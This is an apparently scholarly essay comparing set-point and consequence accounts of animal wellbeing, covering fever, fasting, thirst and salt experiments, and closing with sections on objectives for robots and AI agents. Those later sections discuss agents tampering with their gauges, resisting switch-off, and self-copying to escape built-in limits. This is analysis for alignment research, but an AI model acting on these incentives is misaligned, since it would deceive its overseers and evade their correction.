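Nobody wrote a rat's objective, but biologists also can't assign it a new set-point, so they can't run the experiment with 4 and 8 units of water on living animals. They can get fairly close in three ways. Infection changes how a given temperature or meal affects an animal. Food or water delivered through a stomach tube changes an animal's internal state without the animal tasting anything. Some animals also lower their own set-points for part of the year, such as while they sit on eggs.

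### Infected lizards

The desert iguana, *Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, is a lizard that controls its temperature by moving around. In *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger (1974) describe finding its set-points by putting it in a chamber with one end at room temperature and the other above 50 °C, which would kill it. The lizard moves back and forth between the two ends, from which researchers can infer a high and a low set-point. They can therefore identify the target before seeing what happens to lizards that miss it.

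Lizards injected with bacteria choose warmer places. *Fever and antipyresis in the lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* describes nine lizards in an artificial desert where the daytime temperature ranged from 30 to 55 °C, depending on the spot. After an injection of dead bacteria, their body temperature rose by 2.7 °C the same day. The next day it averaged 41.6 °C, 4.2 °C higher than on a control day. The bacteria were dead, so there was no infection for the fever to fight. The lizards were at the right temperature for their raised set-point, but the consequences of the fever were probably bad for them, with drawbacks and no benefit.

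In *Fever and survival* (1975), Kluger and colleagues infected desert iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, so the animals could not choose their own temperature. The neutral temperature was 38 °C. The warmer lizards survived significantly more often. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?*, a medical review, reports that the lizards at 42 °C survived and all those at 34 °C died.

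Temperatures of 34 °C and 42 °C are equally far from the healthy set-point of 38 °C, so distance from that set-point is a poor guide to how badly off an infected lizard is. A supporter of the distance account can reply that the infection had raised the set-point. *Fever and survival* puts the usual fever at about 2 °C, which would make the new set-point about 40 °C. A lizard at 34 °C would then be six degrees from its set-point, and one at 42 °C would be two degrees from it.

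The reply fits the two extremes, but it also implies that infected lizards should do equally well at 38 and 42 °C, unless being too cold is worse than being too hot. Comparing deaths at those two temperatures would test this only if someone had measured the raised set-point beforehand. The lizards in the artificial desert ran a fever about twice as high. The reply also doesn't explain why an infection should raise the set-point. The obvious explanation is that lizards with a fever are more likely to survive.

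### When warmth helps and when it kills

The same medical review describes a similar experiment done about thirty years later. Jiang and colleagues infected the abdomens of mice and housed them so that their core temperature was either 37.5 or 39.7 °C. The bacteria multiplied rapidly in the cooler mice and stayed under control in the warmer ones.

Fever also benefits some insects and fish. In *Trade-Offs among Immune Mechanisms*, infected caterpillars that had four hours of fever survived more often than those that had none, but fevers of 2, 6 and 24 hours made no significant difference. There may be a best length of fever, although one significant result among four durations could also be partly luck. In *Behavioural fever is a synergic signal amplifying the innate immune response*, zebrafish infected with a potentially deadly virus showed no signs of disease if they could choose warmer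 water, and the researchers could find no virus in them. Infected fish kept at a constant 28 °C fell ill.

In other animals, warmth seems to do harm. *Temperature affects the host hematological and cytokine response following experimental ranavirus infection* followed infected turtles for 30 days at two temperatures, and the warmer group did worse. In *Thermoregulation and survival during sepsis*, Costa, Trajano and colleagues (2024) studied rats with sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection. They caused the sepsis by puncturing each rat's bowel, and kept the rats in a room at 22 or 28 °C. Severely ill rats in the warm room ran a high fever, while those in the cool room became colder than normal.

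| Animal and infection | Survival in the cooler group | Survival in the warmer group |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, bacteria in the abdomen | 0% | 50% |
| Caterpillar, bacteria | under 20% (no fever) | about 50% (four-hour fever) |
| Turtle, ranavirus | 50% at 22 °C | 17% at 28 °C |
| Rat, most severe sepsis | 100% in a room at 22 °C | 20% in a room at 28 °C |

The result for rats is striking but hard to interpret. Costa and colleagues had only seven rats in the warm room and five in the cool one, and they counted deaths over just 12 hours. In the warm room, the infected rats that survived had peak temperatures of 38.3 to 40.1 °C, and those that died had peaks of 40.5 to 41.9 °C. The heat may have killed them, or the sickest rats may have run the highest fevers. The cool room may also have helped in some way other than lowering body temperature.

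*Excess mortality of infected ectotherms induced by warming depends on pathogen kingdom* (Li, Guttmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 192 comparisons from 60 studies of cold-blooded animals. Warmer surroundings made death from bacterial infections 2.25 times as likely, but had no clear effect across all types of infection combined. Most of the bacterial results came from aquatic animals, and none of the studies involved land vertebrates, so the findings don't contradict the work on iguanas. But they do show that heat isn't a general remedy. Removing a fever also seems to do very sick people little good or harm. In the three randomised trials reviewed in *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?*, drugs that lowered patients' temperatures did not improve their outcomes.

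Supporters of the consequence account expect this kind of variety, because the same temperature can affect different animals and microbes differently. But they aren't making a prediction if they decide which temperature was bad only after seeing who dies. Giacometti, Servino and colleagues (2026) made their predictions in advance in *When cold-bloods heat up*, which collected 101 comparisons from 49 species of amphibians and reptiles. They expected stronger fevers in species from places where the temperature varies a lot between day and night, because such species are used to a wide range of temperatures and a fever should be less of a burden to them.

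That prediction was correct. Infected animals warmed themselves by about 0.45 °C more for each extra degree of difference between day and night temperatures. The other main prediction, that reptiles would have stronger fevers than amphibians, was wrong. There were also signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, which may make fever look more common than it is.

Giacometti and colleagues raise a more basic problem for the distance account. Many lizards choose about the same temperature in the laboratory as in the wild, so it makes sense to say they have a set-point. Many amphibians do not choose such consistent temperatures, and their temperature varies with how wet they are, how active they are and what their surroundings offer. A frog of this kind can die of heat even though it may have no stable target temperature from which to measure a distance.

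### A target just below the best temperature

*Dose-dependent behavioural fever responses in desert locusts challenged with the entomopathogenic fungus* lists faster use of energy, slower growth and damage to developing eggs as drawbacks of fever. An animal that basks to keep warm also misses chances to feed and mate, and predators can see it more easily. These drawbacks explain why healthy animals don't keep themselves at fever temperatures all the time.

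The paper on locusts also describes how, in healthy cold-blooded animals, fitness often falls more steeply above the best temperature than below it. Since the animals can't control their temperature perfectly, they tend to aim slightly below the best temperature.

Suppose a lizard's performance is 90 at 36 °C, 96 at 37 °C, 100 at 38 °C and 80 at 39 °C, and that its temperature is always one degree above or below its target, with equal probability. If it aims for 38 °C, its temperature is either 37 or 39 °C, and its average performance is 88. If it aims for 37 °C, its temperature is either 36 or 38 °C, and its average is 95. It should therefore aim for 37 °C, although it performs best at 38 °C.

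When this lizard warms from 37 to 38 °C, it moves away from its set-point and into its best state, so the change is a loss on the distance account. The lizard then turns back towards 37 °C, and Vaughn and colleagues used this turning back to identify set-points. That counts against the possible reply that the lizard's real set-point is 38 °C.

The example also requires a small correction to the consequence account. A set-point can be the level that works best as a target for an animal that often misses it, even if another level would have better effects.

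### Feeding sick mice

Infected animals often stop eating. In *Opposing Effects of Fasting Metabolism on Tissue Tolerance* (2016), Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps them. They infected mice with influenza or *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning, and gave some of the mice extra nutrition.

According to *Journal Club*, a summary of the work for other scientists, feeding through a tube or injecting glucose could kill every mouse infected with *Listeria*. The same number of calories from olive oil or from casein, a milk protein, made no difference. A drug that stops cells from using glucose could save the infected mice. In mice with influenza, however, glucose was protective and the drug killed all of them.

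The extra glucose supplied only about 2% of a mouse's normal calories, so it moved both groups of infected mice about the same small distance towards their usual energy level. Yet it killed the mice with *Listeria* and protected those with influenza. The olive oil supplied the same energy but didn't have the same effect. Distance from an energy set-point can't explain these results.

Wang and colleagues found that feeding had little effect on the number of microbes or the strength of the inflammation, but a large effect on how well the mice tolerated the inflammation. After a dose of bacterial toxin, glucose made seizures worse, and an epilepsy drug prevented them. Mice that could not make ketones, the fuel the body produces from fat during a fast, were more likely to die from the toxin but less likely to die from influenza. The distance account could describe each sick mouse as far from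 a target for ketones or brain activity, but the ketone target would have to be high for mice given the toxin and low for mice with influenza, and the only evidence for where to set it is which mice die.

Mice lose their appetite when infected with either *Listeria* or influenza. *Cross-Talk Between Iron and Glucose Metabolism in the Establishment of Disease Tolerance* reports that this protects them against *Listeria* but harms them when they have influenza. If a mouse with influenza has lowered its target for food, it is following a target that makes it more likely to die. Such a mouse is a real, milder version of the imaginary animal that defends a lethal temperature.

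Studies disagree on whether fasting helps against bacteria. *Fasting increases microbiome-based colonization resistance and reduces host inflammatory responses* cites experiments from 1979 in which mice that had fasted before a dose of *Listeria* survived far more often than fed mice, but also mentions bacterial infections in which fasting did serious harm. Two groups have since reported that fasting makes mice more vulnerable to bacterial toxin, one of the treatments that Wang and colleagues used. In *Feeding-induced resistance to acute lethal sepsis is dependent on hepatic BMAL1*, the blood sugar of vulnerable mice fell below 50 mg/dl after the toxin, compared with about 100 mg/dl in resistant mice. In *Glucose Activates Vagal Control of Hyperglycemia and Inflammation in Fasted Mice*, mice that had fasted for 24 hours did worse than mice that had fasted for 20 hours and then eaten for four.

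Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The mice in these two experiments had used up some of their stores before they received the toxin, whereas a mouse that loses its appetite because of an infection may start out well fed. But the mice in the 1979 experiments had also fasted beforehand, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

Long-term hunger has different effects from a short fast. *Malnutrition drives infection susceptibility and dysregulated myelopoiesis that persists after refeeding intervention* describes chronically underfed mice that received a dose of *Listeria* too small to kill healthy ones. Nearly half became so ill that the researchers had to put them down, while every well-fed mouse survived. So even for one species and one bacterium, whether a food shortage is bad depends on how long it lasts.

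The effect also varies with the microbe and the host. According to *The cold truth*, a 2025 review, alternate-day fasting doubled survival in mice infected with *E. coli*, but a 40% cut in food reduced survival in mice infected with West Nile virus from just under 40% to just over 10%. The review also notes that hungry mice often enter torpor, a state in which the body cools to save energy. The results of experiments on food may therefore be partly due to lower body temperature. In fruit flies, loss of appetite makes *Listeria* more dangerous, the reverse of its effect in mice. *The inert meets the living* expresses doubt that a simple division between bacteria and viruses will hold for every infection, and the results from flies and underfed mice suggest that it won't.

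A microbe can affect how much its host eats. Gorman's *Feed a fever* describes work on mice that survive *Salmonella* infection if they keep eating. The bacterium interferes with signals between the gut and the brain that would otherwise suppress appetite, so the mouse lives longer and the bacterium spreads to more hosts. An animal's appetite can therefore depend partly on what benefits another organism. Here the mouse benefits too, but that won't always be so. The fact that an animal's body defends some level is therefore not good evidence that the level is good for the animal.

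### Saccharin and stomach tubes

Experiments on infection help explain why set-points are where they are. Other experiments examine what animals' brains respond to when the animals find something rewarding.

In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to run to a saccharin solution. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so it could not have brought the rats closer to an energy set-point. The rats kept working for the solution even after many chances to learn that it supplied no energy.

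Two years later, Neal Miller and Marion Kessen reported an experiment on food that reaches the stomach without passing through the mouth. They trained hungry rats in a T-shaped maze. Some rats got milk to drink if they chose the correct arm, and others got the same milk through a tube into the stomach. Both groups learned which way to turn, but the rats that drank the milk learned faster. So a change in the body can be rewarding without any taste, but taste adds a lot to the reward.

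Keramati and Gutkin use a later experiment in which thirsty doves had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which gave some birds water in the mouth and others the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it less as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved their shortage just as well.

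When the birds received part of their water by mouth and part by tube, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. How much they took depended on the water in their bodies rather than on taste, although sensations in the mouth did affect what they would work for.

These results are awkward for a theory in which reward is a reduction in drive. Keramati and Gutkin's reply is that animals go by taste and smell, which lets them learn from a meal before they have digested it. The reward is then

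r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where D is the drive, H is the internal state and K̂ is the estimated effect of the food or drink. The true effect, K, changes the body but not the immediate reward.

Suppose that drive is the square of the shortage and that a bird is five units short of water. If it drinks one unit and estimates the amount correctly, the reward is 25 − 16 = 9. If the unit goes straight into its stomach through a tube, the estimate K̂ is 0 and so is the reward, although the bird is now only four units short. If it drinks half the unit and receives the other half through the tube, K̂ is 0.5 and the reward is 25 − 20.25 = 4.75. For saccharin, K̂ is positive but the actual effect K is 0, so a hungry rat gets a reward each time it consumes some and stays just as hungry.

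This explains the doves well but Miller and Kessen's rats less well, because the rats should have learned nothing from milk they could not taste. Saccharin is also hard to explain if animals learn their estimates from experience. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* proposes that after each taste, K̂ moves a fixed fraction of the way towards K. If the fraction is a tenth, K̂ for saccharin should fall to about 35% of its original value after ten tastes and to about 4% after thirty. Rats that keep working for saccharin must be learning very slowly, or evolution must have fixed part of the estimate, or sweetness must be rewarding in itself.

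The reply also changes the theory's account of reward. An animal is now rewarded for a forecast that it will get closer to its set-point, which may be wrong, rather than for actually getting closer. So even if the distance account of badness is true, an animal's pleasure in eating does not measure how well off it is. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof linking reward to stability holds only if the animal's estimates are right on average.

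### Rats that need salt

Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly if a drug makes them lose sodium. The taste of salt also makes their brains release more dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn which actions bring reward, and the size of this response depends on how much sodium they have. One would expect this if the brain compares the body's sodium with a target.

But the response also depends on taste. It disappears when researchers apply amiloride, which blocks the channels that let rats taste sodium, even though the rat is just as short of sodium as before. Lithium chloride tastes similar to ordinary salt because it stimulates the same nerve fibres. Rats that need sodium and have never tried lithium drink it as readily as salt, even though it does nothing for their shortage. But when they had ten minutes to choose between potassium chloride and sodium, potassium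 made up only about a tenth of what they drank.

The paper on sodium appetite fits simulated rats to the potassium result and then shows that they treat lithium like sodium. The lithium result is a weak test because the model gives both salts the same K̂. Measuring how quickly real rats stop drinking lithium once they have experienced its effects would be more informative.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugary juice and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then put the rats, for the first time, into a state that mimics a severe lack of salt. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted salt in that state.

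An ordinary learning agent would not do this. It would have stored a low value for the salt lever and would have to taste the salt again before changing its mind. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain instead stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by the animal's current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the amount of salt the rat expects from the lever, and m₁ how much it currently wants salt. If the rat expects one unit of salt and m₁ changes from −5 to +5, the lever's value changes from −5 to +5 at once, with no new learning. The rats could also have used a model of the world to work out the consequences of approaching the lever. Millidge and colleagues think this is less likely to be the main mechanism, partly because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

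Millidge and colleagues looked for separate values in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey expecting juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to signs of juice and others more to signs of banana. They point out that one monkey is very little evidence. Still, the result fits several separate drives better than a single number for the animal's total distance from its set-points.

The weight m₁ could depend on the size of the sodium shortage or on how much extra salt would improve the rat's chance of survival. In the experiment these rise together, so the rats' behaviour fits either. Their behaviour also doesn't show which of the two makes a lack of salt bad.

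### Signals that change before the body does

*Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman et al., 2016) recorded cells in the subfornical organ, a small brain region, in mice. These cells become more active when a mouse is short of water, and their activity makes it drink. When a thirsty mouse started drinking, their activity fell within about a minute, well before the water could dilute its blood. The cells also became more active when a mouse ate, before the food had made its blood more concentrated.

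These neurons seem to combine information about the blood's current state with signals from the mouth to predict how that state will change. If they measured only the blood's distance from its set-point, their activity would change only when the blood did. Cooling the mouth also reduces their activity, which may be why ice relieves thirst.

This result refutes the simple idea that thirst reflects the current distance from a set-point. It does not refute every distance theory, because thirst could reflect a forecast of that distance. For several minutes after a long drink, a mouse may be much less thirsty but just as dehydrated as before. Its state has improved a great deal if thirst is what is bad, but hardly at all if the shortage of water is.

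Researchers can also create thirst in animals that have had all the water they need. Millidge and colleagues mention that stimulating certain neurons makes such animals drink within seconds. On the distance account, the animal is in a good bodily state until it starts drinking, and relieving its thirst then makes that state steadily worse.

Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats learned to adjust their temperature in advance. Alcohol cools a rat's body. Each day, the rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, and the experimenters took their temperature every half hour for two hours. On the first day, it fell significantly. By the eighth day, the rats had learned to counteract the alcohol, and their temperature no longer fell. On the ninth day, they received the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

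On the ninth day, the rats' own bodies produced the extra heat that moved them away from their set-point. On the earlier days, the same response had kept them close to it. Keramati and Gutkin describe the response as a way of reducing total deviation, but one can also describe it as protection against the harm that cold does. The experiment does not favour either description, because the alcohol never made a normal temperature dangerous or a low one safe.

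### Birds with less fat and hens that barely eat

Experimenters choose the dangers that laboratory animals face. Field studies can show whether wild animals change the levels they defend when natural dangers change, as the survival models imply they would.

Sparrowhawks disappeared from much of England around 1960 because of pesticides, and returned in the 1970s. Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins (1995), in *Predation Risk and the Cost of Being Fat*, compared the weights of great tits near Oxford over this period. The tits were heavier while the sparrowhawks were gone and became lighter again when the hawks came back.

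Researchers did not control which woods had hawks, so something else that changed over those decades, such as the food supply, could have affected the birds' weight. But the weights moved in the direction that McNamara and colleagues' model predicts, both when the hawks left and when they returned. The earlier study of shorebirds found a similar drop in fat as birds of prey recovered. If the best weight were a fixed property of the bird's body, there would be no reason to expect either change.

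A lighter bird may have a lower target weight, or it may be too frightened to eat enough to reach the old one. Weighing birds cannot distinguish these explanations. Nicholas Mrosovsky and David Sherry described a way to do so in *Animal Anorexias* (1980), a review of animals that fast while food is available. Their examples include the hens of red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, which eat very little while incubating their eggs, and ground squirrels, which lose weight over the hibernation season.

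Suppose a hen weighs 800 grams when she begins to sit on her eggs, and hens like her normally fall to 740 grams by the tenth day. An experimenter takes away her food for several days, and by the tenth day she weighs 690. When food returns, she should eat until she reaches 800 grams if her target weight has stayed the same, or stop at about 740 if it has fallen. Mrosovsky and Sherry concluded from tests of this kind that fasting hens and hibernators defend a lower weight, which falls as the season goes on.

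The animals correct a shortage even in the middle of a fast, which is good evidence that bodies have something like a set-point. The set-point moves during incubation because a hen that leaves her nest to feed lets the eggs cool and exposes them to predators.

The lower target doesn't show that losing weight is good for the hen. By the distance account, a hen at 740 grams on the tenth day is doing well because she is at her target weight. By a version of the consequence account that counts offspring, she is also doing well, because her chicks are more likely to hatch. But if only her own survival counts, she may be worse off than a hen that abandoned her eggs and kept eating. An experimenter could measure how much sitting on the eggs shortens a hen's life and how many more chicks hatch as a result, but still not know which of these measurements reflects what is good for her.

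## Consequences for the objectives of artificial agents

A robot's designer chooses what it will defend, whereas biologists have to infer what a hen's body defends. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot whose battery holds 100 units of charge could program it to keep the charge at 60, to keep the charge above 20, to maximise its chance of still running in a year, or to maximise its empowerment.

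| Objective | Is it bounded? | Does it adapt when the world changes? | Does it reward altering the gauge? | Does it give a reason to resist switch-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the charge at 60 | Yes, at any one moment | No | Yes, if the score uses the reading | Mainly when the charge is off target |
| Keep the charge above 20 | Yes, but hoarding costs nothing | No | Yes, if the score uses the reading | Depends on the scoring |
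| Maximise survival | Yes, but 100% stays out of reach | Yes, if the robot learns of the change | No, if the robot forecasts its real condition | Yes, if being off counts as death |
| Maximise empowerment | Barely | Yes, if the robot learns of the change | Yes, if the robot can control the reading | Yes |

These answers follow from the definitions of the objectives, and most of them come with conditions.

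### Limits, changes and false readings

A robot with a target charge of 60 units gains nothing from a 61st. A robot that has to stay above 20 is as well off at 21 as at 100 for the moment, but a fuller battery makes a later drop below 20 less likely. Surplus charge doesn't affect a one-sided drive, so this robot loses nothing by filling its battery and collecting spares.

A robot can nearly always take another precaution to raise its chance of survival, even though that chance can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves nine robots in every thousand, and raising it to 99.99% saves about one more. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the robot will keep taking precautions if they carry no penalty. Empowerment is limited only while the robot's tools and sensors stay the same. It rises by one bit each time the number of results the robot can bring about doubles, so almost any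 new tool is worth having.

Now suppose that a cold winter makes the battery cut out at 30 units instead of 10. The target robot still treats 25 units as being as bad as 95, because both are 35 away from 60. The threshold robot treats 25 as fine. A robot that maximises survival or empowerment will avoid 25 once it learns about the cold, although it may learn too late.

The robot could also tamper with its battery gauge. If its score depends on the reading, the target robot can get a perfect score by jamming the gauge at 60, even though it then runs out of charge. A robot that forecasts its real chance of survival has no reason to do this, because a false reading would only make it more likely to end up stranded. But this advantage comes from the forecasting. A target robot would also have no reason to tamper if it scored its best estimate of the true charge. And a survival reward that a program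 calculates from the battery reading, as in Yoshida's grid, is as easy to cheat as a target based on that reading.

Empowerment depends on how much an agent can influence its own observations, so it rewards the ability to change the gauge's reading more than any particular reading. A dial that the robot could turn to any of 64 positions would add as much as 6 bits of empowerment, even if the dial were useless.

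### Switching the robot off

If reward is a reduction in drive, the most reward an agent can still earn is its current drive, minus a penalty for later deviations from the set-point. A robot already at its set-point of 60 has a drive of zero, so it can't expect a positive total and loses nothing if someone switches it off. If it is three units below the set-point and drive is the squared gap, it can gain up to 9 by recharging, so it has a reason to resist being switched off until it has recharged.

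Whether the threshold robot has a reason to avoid being switched off depends on how it is scored, a detail that designers could easily overlook. If it earns a point for every step above 20, switching it off deprives it of points it could have earned later. If it instead loses a point for every step below 20, it loses no points by being switched off. The two scoring rules rank every plan in the same way over a fixed number of steps, but they give the robot opposite incentives about being switched off.

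A machine whose target lies outside itself can have a reason to stay on even when the target is met. A machine meant to keep a greenhouse at 22 °C, for example, has a reason to keep running at 22 °C because the greenhouse may cool once nothing is heating it. Many of the targets people give machines are external in this way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, summarise two formal results about the problem. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if an agent can't leave the shutdown state, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown, because shutdown closes off every other outcome. For instance, if an agent could end up in any of four final states, including shutdown, and the rewards were assigned at random, shutdown would be the best state only a quarter of the time. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much theorems of this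 kind establish. A result about most reward functions leaves open whether designers will choose, or training will produce, one of the exceptions.

The other result comes from "The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An agent that is certain of its objective does better by disabling its off switch, unless the human in charge never makes a mistake. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting regardless is worth 2 on average. Letting a human with perfect judgement decide is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. But if the agent is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring to a human who wrongly blocks it one time in ten reduces the expected value to 9.

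It matters whether a robot treats a set-point of 60 units as its designer's best guess or as final. If the robot treats it as a guess, an attempt to switch the robot off is evidence that the guess was wrong. On the consequence account, a set-point is always a guess about which level has the best effects.

### Several bounded objectives

Discussions of AI risk often feature a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its objective has no limit. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that designers should copy living things instead and give an agent several needs, each with a level that counts as enough. One formula that fits the proposal is

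R = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the current level of one variable, sᵢ is its set-point and wᵢ is its importance.

Squaring the shortfalls makes the agent divide its effort between food and water. Suppose it is four units short of food and four units short of water, the weights are 1, and it has time to collect four units in all. If it collects only food, its score is −16. If it collects two units of each, its score is −8. An agent that added up the units collected would score both plans equally, even though extra food does not make up for a lack of water.

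Pihlakas expects an agent with set-points to do its task and then rest. If its target is 100 paperclips, it has no reason to make a 101st, and an extreme effort on one objective would pull it away from the others. It should also be easier to correct, because it assumes that people may change its set-points and so has little reason to plan far ahead or to resist those changes.

The formula doesn't by itself make an agent willing to accept new targets. If a robot wants 60 units of charge and learns that someone is about to change its target to 30, it can predict that its charge will soon be 30 units below its current target. Judged by that target, it would lose 900 points at every step. The designer has to add the willingness to accept new targets separately, and Pihlakas lists this among the details that still need work. Another is how often to switch between needs, since an agent that tried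 to keep food and water perfectly balanced would spend all its time walking between them.

A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort slightly unpleasant won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy itself without the code that makes it lazy, and let the copy keep making the paperclips more secure.

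The squared penalty makes this worse. If there is one chance in a thousand that a thief will take all 100 paperclips, the expected penalty is 100²/1,000 = 10, about the same as being three paperclips short for certain. A fortress that cut the risk to one in ten thousand would lower the expected penalty to 1. Squaring the shortfall keeps an agent from neglecting any one need, but it also gives a lot of weight to large shortfalls that are unlikely to happen.

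Pihlakas agrees that the scenario is plausible and replies that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. He denies that the copy would have no downside for the agent, since the agent would be accountable for whatever the copy did. He also thinks a well-designed agent would value each additional wall less than the last, and would understand that people usually order paperclips to take them away. These are sensible requirements, but most of them are additions to the bounded objective, and an agent without them would still have reason to build the fortress.

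The disagreement depends on how much the agent cares about future deviations. If it cares about them as much as present ones, it has a reason to seek control over anything that might disturb its target, much as a survival maximiser would. If it ignores them, it is safer but not very useful, because it won't recharge before a long trip. Discounting future deviations is a compromise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a theft 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of a theft now, so the agent has little reason to build a fortress, but it would also neglect a slow leak in the roof.

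A bounded agent still has the advantage that people can predict many of its conflicts with them. The robot has little to fight for at 60 units, but at 5 units it will seek the charger. A maximiser could come into conflict with people whenever betraying them would gain it slightly more of whatever it maximises, which could be at any time.

### Care that grows out of vulnerability

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* proposes nearly the opposite, that an agent should have a body that can break, a life that can end and a drive to keep its options open over a long period. It argues that care for others can grow out of these conditions.

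The paper defines an agent's health as its chance of avoiding terminal states over some period, so health is a matter of consequences. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, its motors or its way of choosing actions make a terminal state more likely. In most simulations, the world can't damage these parts. The paper suggests, for example, tying the sharpness of a robot's vision to its energy or letting its joints wear out.

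The argument for care starts with an agent that wants options far into the future. Such an agent needs to understand what causes what, including what other agents can do. Other agents can widen its options by sharing resources and information, or narrow them by competing. When some losses are permanent, keeping useful partners healthy often benefits the agent. Finally, an agent that never fully controls its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, so a partner that reliably coordinates with it can become part of what it regards as itself.

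Such an agent would also be careful about irreversible actions, according to the paper. Smashing a glass jar can't be undone, unlike taking off its lid, so an agent that values its future options has a reason to avoid smashing it. This is an advantage of empowerment over a target for the number of jars on the shelf, which would not distinguish a broken jar from a borrowed one.

As evidence for care, the paper cites a simulation based on the maximum occupancy principle in which an agent shared its world with a pet. When the agent's representation included the pet's state, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more. The programmers had not given it an objective of helping, but they had included the pet's state among the things whose variety the agent valued, which is close to telling it to help.

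The weakest step in the argument is from valuing useful partners to caring about them. Suppose a care robot can bring about 16 results with a patient's cooperation and 8 alone. Cooperation doubles the number of results, a gain of one bit, and this gain is the robot's reason to look after the patient. If a new tool lets the robot bring about all 16 alone, that reason disappears just when the patient would most need the robot to care. The idea that a partner becomes part of the self might fill this gap, but so far it is more of a suggestion than a mechanism.

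The proposal also creates the conflict with overseers described in the last column of the table. Switching the agent off would reduce its empowerment to zero, so anyone who can do so threatens everything it values. The paper concedes that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. The first point is a reasonable worry about other designs. The second assumes that the agent will share its overseers' priorities about whether it should stay on, which is where they are most likely to differ.

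*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) partly shares this outlook. It accepts that engineers might reproduce some lifelike abilities by giving machines homeostatic cost functions, but argues that this approach is incomplete because living things are motivated by maximising entropy under constraints.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

Programmers can test whether vulnerable agents learn to help each other. Yoshida and Man (2025) based the first simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, gets food only if the Possessor passes it. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the Partner's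 energy high. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first kind had a drive that depended only on its own energy. The second had the same drive but could also observe the Partner's energy. The third could not observe the Partner, but the Partner's drive affected its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth kind could observe the Partner and had the combined drive.

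Possessors without the combined drive hardly ever shared food, even when they could see that the Partner was starving. Possessors with the combined drive kept both agents alive for long periods, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy. Those that could see it passed food mostly when the Partner needed it, while the others passed food constantly, just in case.

This is unsurprising given the model's numbers. An agent's drive is about 2.94 higher at low energy than at high energy. A well-fed Possessor that passes its food has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, so passing raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without coupling, nothing offsets that increase. With a coupling weight of 0.5, helping a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's own drive by 1.47. Over a single step, any weight above 0.1 would make sharing worthwhile.

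It is more surprising that the uncoupled Possessors didn't learn to share out of self-interest, since the run ended for both agents if the Partner starved. The form of the reward may explain this, because a well-fed agent rewarded for reducing drive loses nothing when the run ends. This indifference makes a set-point agent easy to switch off, but it also gives the agent no reason to keep alive a partner on whom its own future depends. An agent that maximised survival or empowerment might have learned to share without coupling, as the embodiment proposal implies, but Yoshida and Man did not test one.

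The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and again in an open field where both agents could move and have accidents that left them unable to feed themselves. In another version, the Possessor could not read the Partner's energy directly. Instead, each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The Possessor learned what its own displays meant and used this to interpret the Partner's.

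In the corridor, pairs survived about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only observed its Partner, about 2,150 when it was only coupled to the Partner, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it did both. Coupled Possessors that had never learned to interpret the displays still kept the pair alive for 1,100 to 1,650 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and can't fully explain.

The experiments show that this kind of agent helps when its drive is coupled to another's need, and that seeing the need is not enough. The designers put this care in by hand, as a term in an equation. A coupled agent also inherits the problem with gauges, because its drive depends on a reading of the need and not on the need itself. If it judges a patient's hunger from the patient's face, anything that produces a contented expression, including a sedative, will lower its drive even if the patient is still hungry.

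### Language models with a target to keep

Users can give language models, the systems behind chatbots, an objective in words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether these models stick to a bounded objective. They ran ten trials of 100 steps on each task with both Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

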